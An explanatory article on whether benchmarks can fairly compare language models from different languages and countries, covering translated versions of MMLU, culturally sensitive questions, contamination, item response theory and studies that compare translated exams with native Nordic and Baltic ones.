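# Can benchmarks fairly compare AI models from different languages and countries?

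## What a fair comparison of models would require

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to write text of its own. Researchers and developers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, each with a scoring rule. The scores appear in launch announcements, league tables and government reports, often as evidence that one company or country has overtaken another. Suppose a model trained mostly on English text scores ten points higher on a benchmark than a model trained on a mix with much more Chinese. The gap could mean that the first model is more able, or that the benchmark suited it better.

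How a model compares with its rivals can depend heavily on the choice of test. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 models, compares the strongest configuration, V4-Pro-Max, with several rivals on two sets of short factual questions. On SimpleQA-Verified, which is in English, V4-Pro-Max scored 57.9 and the best rival 75.6, a gap of almost 18 points. On Chinese-SimpleQA, it scored 84.4 and the best rival 85.9, a gap of 1.5 points. The two sets contain different questions, so topic and difficulty may account for some of the change.

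### What moves a score besides ability

The language of the test is the most obvious influence. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets. Of all the language versions of these datasets, 56% were translations from English and 36% were native, meaning that people wrote them in the language of the test from the start. Translation can damage a question badly. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) checked samples of the benchmarks in use for Icelandic. In one reading-comprehension item, the answer options were all countries or other political territories, but the Icelandic version translated the correct answer, Turkey, as *kalkúnn*, the bird. A capable model may guess the intended meaning, but then the item partly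 tests how well the model can undo a bad translation.

A native benchmark avoids that problem but usually introduces another, which is that it also tests local knowledge. Some questions are culturally sensitive, meaning that answering them requires knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. These questions are a poor measure of how well a model reasons, because they favor models that have read more about the place in question. For example, a question about the appeals courts of Texas favors a model that has read a great deal about the United States, and a question about household registration in China favors one that has read about China.

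A fair comparison also has to account for contamination, the presence of a benchmark's own test questions or answers in a model's training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect by training copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One copy was trained on 15,000 clean examples, and a second on 10,000 clean examples plus six entire benchmarks, each repeated three times. The second copy averaged 53.3% on those six benchmarks, against 42.5% for the first. It scored 40.0% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, against 21.7% for the first copy, but the two scored the same on another contest, AMC. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%. Clean training can therefore raise scores more than contamination does, so a sudden rise does not by itself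 show whether a model was contaminated.

Contamination also carries over from one language to another. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that had seen the English version of a test did suspiciously well on its translations too. Readers can rarely check for this, because 87% of the 23 model releases in the audit included no contamination analysis.

A developer can raise a score without using the test questions. Benchmark-targeted optimization means training toward a benchmark's style or scoring, for example by generating a hundred thousand new problems in the format of AIME, or by teaching a model always to pick an option because wrong guesses lose no points. People often confuse this with contamination, and the technical literature does not always separate the two. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes three levels of contamination: exact copies of test items,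 items with the same meaning in other words, and items drawn from roughly the same distribution as the test. Training on the third kind is closer to benchmark-targeted optimization, since it need not involve any test questions.

New questions can help distinguish contamination from training on a benchmark's style. A contaminated model has learned the answers to the original questions, so its score should fall on new ones in the same style. A model that has trained on the style should keep its score on those questions and do worse only when the style changes. It may not do worse even then, because practice on a hundred thousand contest problems can teach real mathematics. Testing whether it has requires questions other than those in the original benchmark.

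Finally, a fair comparison requires similar test conditions, which are easy to overlook because they are often not reported with the score. *Lost in Translation* (2026) notes in its review of earlier experiments that model outputs change with the wording and layout of the prompt. DeepSeek's V4 models have three settings for how long they reason before answering, and the highest adds a special instruction before the user's text. For its base models (models that have completed the first large stage of training but have not yet learned to follow instructions), DeepSeek put zero to 25 solved examples before the question, depending on the benchmark. On tasks that involve tools, results also depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. DeepSeek ran its three base models under identical settings within each benchmark, but comparisons between companies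 seldom do this.

### Training languages and the developer's country

The share of Chinese in a model's training data does not reliably show whether the model is Chinese or American, because developers in both countries train on English, Chinese and many other languages. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 119 languages, according to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026). DeepSeek trained V4 on more than 32 trillion tokens, with a larger multilingual collection than before, and tested it on both English and Chinese exams.

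Developers outside China can also use Chinese text. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) describes several collections that anyone can download. One has 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages, and 227 billion of those tokens, or 3.6%, are Chinese. In another, ROOTS, Chinese makes up about 259 of 1,600 gigabytes, or roughly a sixth. An international research collaboration used ROOTS to train its model BLOOM.

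The amount of Chinese or English in a leading model's training data is mostly unknown. None of the eight closed models that Uppadhyay and colleagues audited came with a breakdown of its training languages. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* uses six assumed mixtures for a recent Qwen model because Alibaba has not published the real one. Explanations that attribute a score to the amount of Chinese in a model's training are therefore usually inferences, sometimes based on little more than where the company is located.

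### Validity and measurement invariance

School examiners faced these problems long before anyone tested a language model, and much of their vocabulary is useful here. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by three American professional bodies (AERA, APA and NCME), defines validity as how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular purpose. By this definition, no test is valid or invalid in itself. A mathematics exam might support the claim that a student is ready for a harder course but not the claim that her teacher is good. An interpretation can fail because the test leaves out part of what it should cover, or because the scores reflect something irrelevant, as when long-winded word problems turn a mathematics exam into a reading exam.

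Language model benchmarks often try to measure an abstract ability, such as reasoning, that nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to infer the ability from several tests. Scores on different mathematics benchmarks should correlate to some degree, and the pattern of correlations should distinguish mathematics from other skills. If the mathematics scores don't correlate, at least some of the benchmarks are measuring something else.

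Comparing groups takes a further condition, measurement invariance: equally able test-takers from different groups must have the same chance on each question. The psychometrician William Meredith gave the formal version in 1993, and *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) applies it to language models:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the observed score, ξ is the true ability, y is a particular level of that ability, g is the group, and F is the probability distribution of the score. In words, once the ability is known, the group adds no further information about the score. The groups' average scores can still differ under invariance, and if one group is better, an invariant test will show it.

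### A worked example

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, from a table of right and wrong answers. The simplest member is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where p is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the ability of the test-taker and δ is the difficulty of the question. Ability and difficulty share one scale. The function σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability: σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. An advantage of one unit gives 73%, and an advantage of two units gives 88%. More elaborate versions add a term for how sharply a question separates strong from weak test-takers, and another for lucky guesses. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, uses IRT to compare models, and the research organization Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities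 Index in a related way.

If two models, A and B, both have ability θ = 1 and every question on a test has difficulty δ = 0, each model answers a question correctly with probability σ(1), or 73.1%. Suppose a quarter of the questions are then replaced with ones that require knowledge of a country that appears little in B's training data. These are as hard as the rest for A but one unit harder for B, whose chance of answering each correctly is σ(0), or 50%. B's expected score is then 0.75 × 73.1 + 0.25 × 50 = 67.3%, which is 5.8 points below A's even though the two models have equal ability.

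A longer test with the same proportions of questions would reduce random error but not the 5.8-point loss. An analyst who assumed that each question was equally hard for both models would estimate B's ability at about 0.72 instead of 1. If the special quarter of the questions had required knowledge of a country that B knew well and A did not, A would have lost the 5.8 points instead.

The formula also helps interpret DeepSeek's two results. Scores near the top of the scale bunch together, so part of the narrowing from 17.7 points to 1.5 might come from the Chinese test being easier. If we treat the questions within each test as equally hard, the English gap corresponds to 0.81 units of ability and the Chinese gap to 0.12. By this crude calculation, most of the narrowing remains after accounting for the difference in difficulty.

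A shift of one unit is realistic. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about a hundred models on two translated benchmarks: MGSM, a set of school arithmetic problems in 11 languages, and Global MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects in seven. They allowed for some languages being harder overall, then looked for individual questions whose difficulty still differed from the English version. On average, 48.3% of the MGSM questions and 31.8% of the Global MMLU questions differed significantly. The mean shift was 1.14 units on MGSM and 1.50 on Global MMLU. Pooled across both benchmarks, the shift changes the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. Question difficulty was more consistent across languages in science and medicine than in other subjects.

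So the size of the shifts in the worked example is, if anything, modest. But every shift in the example hurts B, whereas Dhar and colleagues counted shifts in both directions, and questions that become easier offset some of those that become harder. Their experiment also compared versions of a question in different languages, with the same models answering each version. If a bad translation makes a question harder for all models by the same amount, every score drops but the ranking stays the same. The ranking goes wrong when the shift depends on what a model was trained on, which they did not test. All their models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

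A deeper problem is that the formula depends only on the difference θ − δ. If every question were one unit harder for B, the answers would look exactly like those of a model one unit less able, and no statistical method could tell the two apart from the answers alone. Analysts get around this with anchors, which are questions they assume are equally hard for every model. Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. This choice is sensible, but it still assumes that those questions are equally hard in every language.

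PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, illustrates the full procedure. OECD's *Are PISA mathematics scores comparable across countries and languages?* explains that experts from the participating countries review the questions, and statisticians then check each question in each of 125 groups defined by country and language. If a question's results in one group don't fit the international pattern, the statisticians give it a separate difficulty value for that group and stop using it to link the group's scores to the international scale. In 115 of the groups, more than 85% of the mathematics questions kept their common values. In Viet Nam, however, 34 of 87 reading questions needed their own values, and the OECD could not establish a strong link to the international reading scale.

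PISA can do this because many students in each group take the test. A comparison of two leading models has only one model in each group. Even a hundred models are a poor substitute for a sample of students, because many models are closely related, built by the same company or from the same starting model.

### Three questions a comparison might answer

Validity depends on how the scores are interpreted, so a comparison needs a stated purpose before anyone can call it fair. People who cite benchmarks across languages and countries usually want to know which model is more capable in general, which serves the users of a given language better, or which country's developers are ahead.

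If the test is meant to measure general ability, the quarter of it where B lost the 5.8 points is a defect. The remedy is to remove such questions or balance them with questions that favor B, and to look for agreement across several benchmarks and languages. Balancing requires a decision about weights, because there is no technical answer to how many questions on Chinese law should offset ten on American law.

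For users, the same quarter may be the most useful part of the test. If B's customers live in the country that B knows little about, they will ask questions like these and B will serve them worse, so removing the questions would hide a real weakness. A comparison for users in Shanghai should be in Chinese as people there write it and should include questions that need local knowledge. Even a well-translated American exam would be a poor substitute. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4-Pro-Max is nearly as good as the best rival at answering short factual questions in Chinese, but much worse in English.

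Which country's developers are ahead is the hardest of the three questions to test, because someone has to choose the models that represent each country. The answer can depend on whether they pick the best model on sale or the best that anyone can download, on the date of the comparison, and on how much computing time each question is allowed. Companies also have unreleased models that outsiders cannot test. Questions about local knowledge mostly make this comparison less reliable, since a high score on Chinese facts may reflect a decision about what text to collect more than skill at building models. Contamination and benchmark-targeted optimization do more harm here than in the comparison for users, because a customer can try a model on her own work and find out within a week that its score was too high, while a claim about national standing often rests on the published scores alone.

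## What happens when an American exam is translated

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in English whose translations became the usual way to test models in other languages. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam and the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools. Every question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. In 2020 the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and online workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at 89.8%, partly by educated guess.

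Many of the questions are plainly American. In one law question, an encyclopedia salesman drives past a sign warning off trespassers and is injured by explosives buried in the driveway. The test-taker must decide whether the salesman can recover damages, and the answer key follows American tort law.

MMLU was convenient to translate because it covers many subjects, a program can mark it by comparing letters, and it was already a standard test in English. Researchers used ChatGPT to translate it into 26 languages in 2023. *Testing AI Performance in Multiple Languages* (Makaryan, 2024) reports that OpenAI followed in September 2024 with MMMLU, a version in 14 languages produced by professional human translators. One English exam can yield dozens of translations, whereas native exams, such as C-Eval and CMMLU in Chinese, usually cover a single language.

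### How much of the exam depends on American knowledge

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou et al., 2025) is the most thorough attempt to measure MMLU's cultural content. Its 200 professional and volunteer annotators read 2,850 questions in English, 50 drawn at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They judged whether answering each question correctly depended on knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. At least three annotators reviewed each question, and a label was kept if at least half of them chose it. Questions with one or more of these labels counted as culturally sensitive, and the rest as culturally neutral.

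This method classified 792 questions, or 28%, as culturally sensitive, most often because they required regional knowledge. North America accounted for 64.5% of the region labels and Europe for 20.4%. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture labels and East Asian culture for 3.1%. Of the questions labeled Western, 73.9% required knowledge of the United States. In the humanities, 68% of questions were culturally sensitive, compared with about 3% in science, technology and mathematics.

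One of the sensitive questions lists four statements about voting in the United States. The false one is that a registered voter with a GED, an American certificate equivalent to finishing high school, is less likely to vote than a high-school dropout. Even with a flawless Chinese translation, the reader would need to know what a GED is and something about American turnout. A neutral question describes a factory that stops its machine when the average diameter of 30 ball bearings strays too far from 1.25 centimeters. The test-taker has to work out what happens if the check misses a real fault, and the answer is the same in any country.

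The 28% depends on a broad definition. The longer first version of *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) includes the annotators' guidelines, which classify logical fallacies and Hume's idea of practical reason as Western cultural knowledge, though students in Beijing learn about both. Another question in the sensitive group concerns the implicit costs of a "Mom & Pop" business, an American phrase for a small family firm. Anyone who knows what an opportunity cost is can answer it without knowing the phrase. The figure is therefore better read as the share of questions with recognizably local content than as the share that would be harder for a model trained mostly on Chinese.

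### What happened to the rankings

Singh and colleagues then tested 14 models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In each language, they ranked the models on all 2,850 questions and checked how the order changed on each subset. On average, 3.4 models changed rank on the neutral questions, by a combined 3.7 places, and 5.7 models changed rank on the sensitive questions, by a combined 7.3 places.

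These numbers are totals for all 14 models, so a combined 7.3 places is about half a place per model. Chinese was among the most affected languages. On its sensitive questions, 12 of the 14 models moved, by 16 places in total, but none moved more than three. The two large open-weight models moved less than the mid-sized ones.

Some of the contrast between the subsets comes from their sizes. The neutral questions make up 72% of the full sample, so a ranking based on them can hardly differ much from the full ranking. The sensitive subset is less than half as large as the neutral one, which makes its rankings noisier. It would be fairer to compare it with random subsets of the same size, 792 questions. However, Singh and colleagues also report more instability on sensitive questions in Global MMLU Lite, a smaller edition with 200 questions of each kind per language, which is some evidence that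 size alone does not explain the result.

The subsets also cover different subjects. Humanities questions make up 55.8% of the sensitive subset and 10.1% of the neutral one, while science, technology and mathematics questions make up 2.9% and 45.0%. A model that is relatively good at mathematics would therefore drop on the sensitive questions even if it had as much knowledge of America as other models.

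The larger of the two Qwen2.5 models dropped one place on sensitive questions in all ten of the widely used languages for which Singh and colleagues had human translations or originals. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B rose one place in nine of the ten. Part of the reason may be that the American exam favored the American model, but the same shifts appeared in English, where no translation was involved, and the experiment can't separate knowledge of American culture from strength in the humanities. To do that, researchers would have to compare sensitive and neutral questions within the same subject and at similar difficulty.

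### Mistranslated questions

Even a perfect translation would keep the American content, and actual translations add faults of their own. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) measured these faults in EU20, a suite of five English benchmarks that the translation service DeepL translated into 20 European languages. The five are MMLU, ARC (school science), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short passage.

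Some of the faults were mechanical. In HellaSwag, 327 of 10,042 questions had empty answer options in at least one language, probably because DeepL struggled with options that were only sentence fragments. Missing content was rarer in MMLU, where it affected 678 of 280,840 translated questions, or 0.2%. In ARC, the questions were mostly intact, but the solved examples shown to models beforehand came from a different mix of easy and hard questions than in English, so models took the English and translated tests under slightly different conditions.

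To find errors of meaning, Thellmann and colleagues had three language models mark the faulty passages in each translation. They counted an error if at least two models found one of the same type. Of the translated MMLU questions, 66.3% had no error by this standard, compared with 72.6% for ARC and only 19.3% for HellaSwag. Depending on the language, between 150 and 322 of every 1,000 MMLU questions contained a mistranslation or similar inaccuracy. Across all 20 languages, the models rated 81.9% of these inaccuracies as major, meaning they impaired the sense. Clumsy style was less common and nearly always minor. Translations into Germanic and Romance languages generally had fewer errors than those into Baltic and Balkan ones, but the choice of benchmark affected quality more than the language did. Longer texts were translated less well.

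People did not check these judgments on any large scale. Native speakers were much harsher in an Icelandic study by Ingimundarson and colleagues. Three of the researchers, all trained in both Icelandic linguistics and language technology, rated sample questions from 12 benchmarks as valid, flawed or severely flawed. They rated less than 10% of the machine-translated MMLU sample as valid, although it had only 28 questions and the raters often disagreed. They found none of the 250 HellaSwag questions they read valid. People had translated and adapted WinoGrande, a test of common sense, for Iceland, and none of the 109 questions sampled from that version were severely flawed.

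The errors they describe go well beyond awkward phrasing. In a science question about Louis Pasteur and the bacteria in milk, the translation renamed him Louis Guðmundsson, which removed the clue in his name. One entry in another translation was the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. Two leaderboards used different Icelandic versions of ARC. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced both, but the raters found 55% of one sample valid and only 20% of the other, so the same translator can evidently produce very different tests depending on how people use it.

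The raters' most severe label for Icelandic MMLU questions covered obviously poor machine translation as well as wrong answers. A model can often work out what a poor translation means, so the ratings don't show that translation makes models fail nine in ten of the questions. Neither the Icelandic study nor the EU20 study measured how much the faults changed models' scores or ranks.

### How a bad translation can raise a score

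Mistranslation can raise scores as well as lower them. One ARC question in English is "Which protist is a bi-flagellate autotroph?" The Icelandic version used by EuroEval, a European leaderboard, translates "protist" as *mótefni* ("antibody") and leaves "bi-flagellate autotroph" in English. The wrong noun makes the question harder, but the leftover English makes it easier for a model that learned its biology from English textbooks. Such a model may be able to answer with very little Icelandic.

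Training data can produce a similar effect. In the longer version of their study, Singh and colleagues compared human and machine translations of the culturally sensitive questions in French, Korean and Yoruba. In French, models generally did better on the human translation. In Yoruba, a West African language with far less text online, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did markedly better on the machine translation. Singh and colleagues suggest that these models learned much of their Yoruba from machine-translated text, so the machine-translated exam was closer to what they were trained on. If so, the worse translation produced the higher score, and a user who writes ordinary Yoruba would find the models weaker than that score suggests.

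People sometimes speak of a "translation tax", as if translation changed every score by a fixed amount. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, tested that idea on English exams translated into Chinese. They began by splitting the effect into two parts. In slightly simplified notation,

s = n + c + e

where s is a model's score on the translated test, n is the score it would get if the same questions were in natural Chinese, c is what it gains from leftover English cues, and e is the effect of distorted meaning, which is normally negative. Nobody can observe n directly, so Lin and colleagues approached it in several ways.

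In one experiment, Lin and colleagues took 228 questions from OpenAI's Chinese MMLU and 100 from Belebele, a reading test. A DeepSeek model translated the Chinese back into English, and three OpenAI models answered both the English originals and the round-trip versions. After the worst back-translations were removed, the models scored 2.2 points higher on the originals, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 4.4. Without GPT-5.4 mini, which often returned no readable answer, the gap was 1.5 points and the interval included zero. Even the larger gap is hard to interpret, because the models might have lost useful cues in the round trip, but translating any question twice also degrades it.

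They also compared the Chinese MMLU questions with 545 questions from INCLUDE, a collection of locally written exams. These were the scores, in percent.

| Model | Developer's country | Translated MMLU | Native Chinese exams |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | United States | 78.4 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | United States | 67.4 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | United States | 80.3 | 79.1 |
| DeepSeek Chat | China | 76.7 | 84.5 |
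| Qwen Max | China | 72.7 | 85.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | China | 61.2 | 57.2 |

GPT-4o beat Qwen Max by 5.7 points on the translated exam but lost to it by 6.9 on the native ones, so someone choosing between them would get a different answer depending on the exam. But the translated and native exams contain different questions, so this doesn't show that translation caused the reversal. Qwen Max and DeepSeek Chat may know more of what Chinese schools teach, or have seen more questions like those on the native exams. GLM-4.5, which is also Chinese, did slightly better on the translated exam, though the difference was within the margin of error.

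The most informative experiment changed only the wording of the questions. A DeepSeek model rewrote 119 of the translated MMLU questions in more natural Chinese, with instructions to preserve the meaning, the options and the correct answer. Five models then scored 2.5 points higher on average, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.1. The average gain shrank to 0.9 points when Lin and colleagues kept only the 46 rewrites that two human reviewers had both approved. If leftover English phrasing had been helping the models much, the rewriting should have lowered their scores. For capable models working in Chinese, an unnatural translation therefore seems more likely to lower scores slightly, or to have no overall effect, than to raise them.

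The gain was concentrated in questions that all three OpenAI models had answered correctly in English but at least one had missed in Chinese. The five models gained 10.3 points on these questions and lost 1.5 points on those the OpenAI models had all answered correctly in both languages. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that translation harms some questions much more than others. That is plausible, but part of the contrast would appear anyway. Questions chosen because a model missed them tend to look easier on a second attempt, and results on questions that every model answered correctly can only stay the same or get worse.

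### When translation errors change a ranking

If two models, A and B, take the same translated test, the formula gives the difference between their scores:

s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub> = (n<sub>A</sub> − n<sub>B</sub>) + (c<sub>A</sub> − c<sub>B</sub>) + (e<sub>A</sub> − e<sub>B</sub>)

The last two terms vanish if cues and mistranslation affect both models equally.

Suppose model A would answer 82% of a test correctly in natural Chinese and model B 80%, and that mistranslation ruins a tenth of the questions. If both models have to guess on the ruined questions, A scores 76.3% and B 74.5%, so A stays ahead by nearly the same margin. Now suppose B was trained on a lot of badly translated text and can recover the intended meaning of half the ruined questions. B's score rises to 77.3%, which puts it ahead of A even though it is weaker in natural Chinese. The translation is the same in both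 cases, but in the second B copes with its errors better than A does.

In the rewriting experiment, the three American models gained 2.4 points from natural wording and the two Chinese models gained 2.5. This is the best direct evidence that translation hurts the two groups equally, but the interval for the difference runs from −5.3 to 5.8 points. That range easily includes an imbalance large enough to reverse the two-point lead in my example.

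An earlier run seemed to show a clear difference between American and Chinese models. Lin and colleagues traced the difference to a bug that printed the option letters twice, combined with erratic replies from GLM-4.5. They then left that model out of the main analysis.

Evidence from other languages suggests that translation affects some models more than others. In Korean, Singh and colleagues found that Command R+ and Aya Expanse 32B, both from the Canadian company Cohere, did better on the human translation than on the machine one. The difference was smaller for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the larger Qwen2.5 model. The choice of translator therefore changed the gaps between models' scores, although the comparison covered only three languages.

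### Does translation at least hold the content constant?

Translated benchmarks have an advantage over native exams, which differ in topic, format and difficulty and are therefore hard to compare across languages, as Thellmann and colleagues note. If a model scores 85% on an exam in English and 70% on the same exam translated into Latvian, harder topics can't explain the drop.

This is a good argument for using a translated exam to compare one model's performance in several languages, but a much weaker one for using it to compare two models in Chinese. Both models would also answer the same questions on an exam originally written in Chinese. The questions need to suit the purpose of the comparison, and matching them to American questions doesn't help with that.

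A question can also change in difficulty when its content stays the same. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models do better when a question's cultural setting matches its language. A question about American voting may therefore be harder in Chinese than in English, even for a model that knows the facts and reads both languages well. This is consistent with Dhar and colleagues' finding that nearly a third of translated MMLU questions changed in relative difficulty.

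Lin and colleagues checked 228 questions from OpenAI's Chinese MMLU and found that two, both in high-school world history, were entirely different from the English questions they were supposed to translate. They also cite a survey of more than 2,000 multilingual benchmarks, in which results on translated benchmarks had a correlation of 0.47 with local people's judgments of the models, compared with 0.68 for native benchmarks.

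### What human translators can repair

Human translators can correct wrong words, restore missing answer options and make the text read naturally. For Global MMLU, professionals reviewed machine translations into Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish and changed 38.5% of the questions. Volunteers reviewing 11 other languages changed 17.7%, but Singh and colleagues caution that the difference probably reflects how much time the reviewers had rather than how good the translations were.

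A label such as "human-translated" doesn't guarantee a good translation. The mismatched history questions came from a professional translation, and the Icelandic question with the bird in place of Turkey came from a benchmark whose makers said they had used no machine translation. Automatic checks may not be reliable either. Thellmann and colleagues used a program that scores translation quality to compare versions of MMLU in five languages, and DeepL's unedited output scored higher than the human-edited Global MMLU in all five. DeepL's translations may have been better, especially in Romanian, where volunteers had edited only some of the questions. The program may also give higher scores to phrasing typical of machine translation.

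Better translation leaves the American content in place. Ingimundarson and colleagues give the example of an ARC question about why Nevada gets so little rain, which is poorly suited to Icelandic pupils. Localization also adapts the content to the country. *Building a European Multilingual Evaluation Dataset* (2026) describes a project in which the European Commission's translation department and a network of university translation programs are localizing MMLU into 11 European languages. But replacing American tort law with French law can change the correct answer and the difficulty, which makes it a new question. More thorough localization therefore makes it harder to claim that the exam's content has been held constant.

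Another remedy is to drop the culturally sensitive questions, but this shifts MMLU toward science and cuts the humanities' share from 22.8% to 10.1%. Singh and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores for the sensitive and neutral questions. That makes the American content visible, but Global MMLU adds no questions about other cultures. A developer choosing a model for users in Shanghai would learn how well the model answers questions about the United States in Chinese, but very little about its knowledge of China.

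## Translated and local exams compared in five Nordic and Baltic languages

A flawed translated exam may still be good enough for choosing between models if it leads to the same choice as a local exam. Most of the world's languages have no reliable tests apart from machine-translated ones, according to *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026). In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) checked how well translated MMLU substitutes for local tests in five languages that have them: Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian.

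In each language, 29 models answered about 2,800 MMLU questions in DeepL's translation, then one or two tests that people had written in that language. There were seven local tests in all:

- Skolprov has 545 questions from the Swedish university entrance exam and from licensing exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and audiologists.
- Exam-ET has 1,614 questions from Estonian school exams.
- DanishCitizenTest has 668 questions from the official exams for citizenship and residence permits.
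- NRK-Quiz has 3,600 quiz questions from Norway's public broadcaster.
- SwedishFacts has 1,292 questions about Swedish public figures and sports events.
- The other two are the Estonian and Lithuanian parts of INCLUDE, a collection of local exams from many countries.

All 29 models are open-weight, and most are small or mid-sized. Seven have fewer than 2 billion parameters, seven have 70 billion or more, and the largest has 123 billion. The results may not apply to the leading commercial models.

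### Why similar rankings are weak evidence

Thellmann and colleagues first compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs ranked in the same order on both tests minus the share ranked in the opposite order. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. Agreement with translated MMLU ranged from 0.89 for Skolprov to 0.51 for SwedishFacts. Ignoring ties, this means that about 22 of the 406 possible pairs among the 29 models changed order for Skolprov, and about 100 did for SwedishFacts.

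Most of these values look high, but they may partly reflect the models' enormous differences in size, since strong models tend to do well on any test. The models fall into four size classes, and 315 of the 406 pairs consist of models from different classes. If two tests both ranked every larger class above every smaller one, but their rankings within each class were unrelated, they would agree on those 315 pairs and on about half of the other 91, which gives a τ of 0.78. Size alone can therefore produce high agreement, although real models don't sort so neatly by size.

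The top of the ranking was also less stable than one would expect from τ. The same five models led translated MMLU and Skolprov, but only one was in the top three on both, the fewest possible when the top fives match. None of the seven local tests had the same top three as translated MMLU. Chance may explain part of this, since a score of 80% on 545 questions has a standard error of 1.7 points. Still, the top positions are the ones that matter when comparing two countries' best models.

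### What the translated score adds

To separate the value of the translated exam from general model strength, Thellmann and colleagues fitted two formulas to the 29 scores on each local test:

Baseline: y = α + β<sub>1</sub>s + β<sub>2</sub>b

Extended: y = α + β<sub>1</sub>s + β<sub>2</sub>b + β<sub>3</sub>x

Here y is a model's score on the local test, s is the logarithm of its parameter count, b is its score on the reading test Belebele in the same language, and x is its score on translated MMLU. The αs and βs are constants chosen to fit the data. R² is the share of the variation in local scores that a formula accounts for, and ΔR² is how much R² rises when x is added.

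For Skolprov, adding the translated exam to a baseline of size and reading ability raised R² from .856 to .984, a ΔR² of .128. The exam explained about nine-tenths of the 14.4% of variation that the baseline had left unexplained. ΔR² is hard to compare between tests because it cannot exceed the variation left unexplained by the baseline. The table therefore also gives ΔR² as a share of that variation.

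| Local test | Culturally sensitive questions | τ | Baseline R² | ΔR² | Share of remainder | Evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | 14.3% | .89 | .856 | .128 | 89% | robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 69.3% | .87 | .890 | .076 | 69% | robust |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | 85.8% | .85 | .934 | .041 | 62% | robust |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | 45.1% | .88 | .954 | .024 | 53% | robust |
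| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 16.5% | .72 | .818 | .059 | 32% | marginal |
| DanishCitizenTest | 95.4% | .82 | .951 | .009 | 18% | marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 97.8% | .51 | .353 | .035 | 5% | null |

Thellmann and colleagues called an effect robust if it was statistically significant, the interval for β<sub>3</sub> excluded zero, and the effect stayed significant when they left out any one of the 17 model families. The two marginal effects were significant with all 29 models but failed at least one of the other checks. For example, both lost significance without Alibaba's Qwen models.

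For SwedishFacts, the translated score added no significant information (p = .242), but with only 29 models, this doesn't prove that it is useless. The interval for β<sub>3</sub> runs from −0.10 to 0.33. When Thellmann and colleagues also controlled for each model's score on the English MMLU, the interval lay just above zero, although the effect was still not significant (p = .092). For the other six tests, the translated score remained significant after this control, so it contained information that the English score did not.

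Model size and reading ability already account for 95% of the variation on the Danish citizenship test, which leaves little for any other test to add. A low ΔR² therefore doesn't necessarily make the translated exam a bad substitute. The translated exam ranks models on the citizenship test fairly well (τ = .82), but a much simpler prediction would also do so.

A high R² also does not show that a test treats developers from different countries equally. Suppose translated MMLU understated the scores of the four Qwen models by three points each, and scores had a standard deviation of 20 points. The error would amount to only about 0.3% of the total variation. To find such a bias, researchers would have to check whether Chinese models systematically did better on the local tests than their translated scores predicted. Thellmann and colleagues did not report this comparison.

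### Does local content explain the differences?

The shares of culturally sensitive questions in the table come from GPT-5.2, which labeled the questions in the local tests using categories adapted from Global MMLU. In a sample of 500 questions, its labels matched the majority label of three professional annotators 90.6% of the time. It was more likely to label a neutral question sensitive than the reverse, so the shares may be slightly too high.

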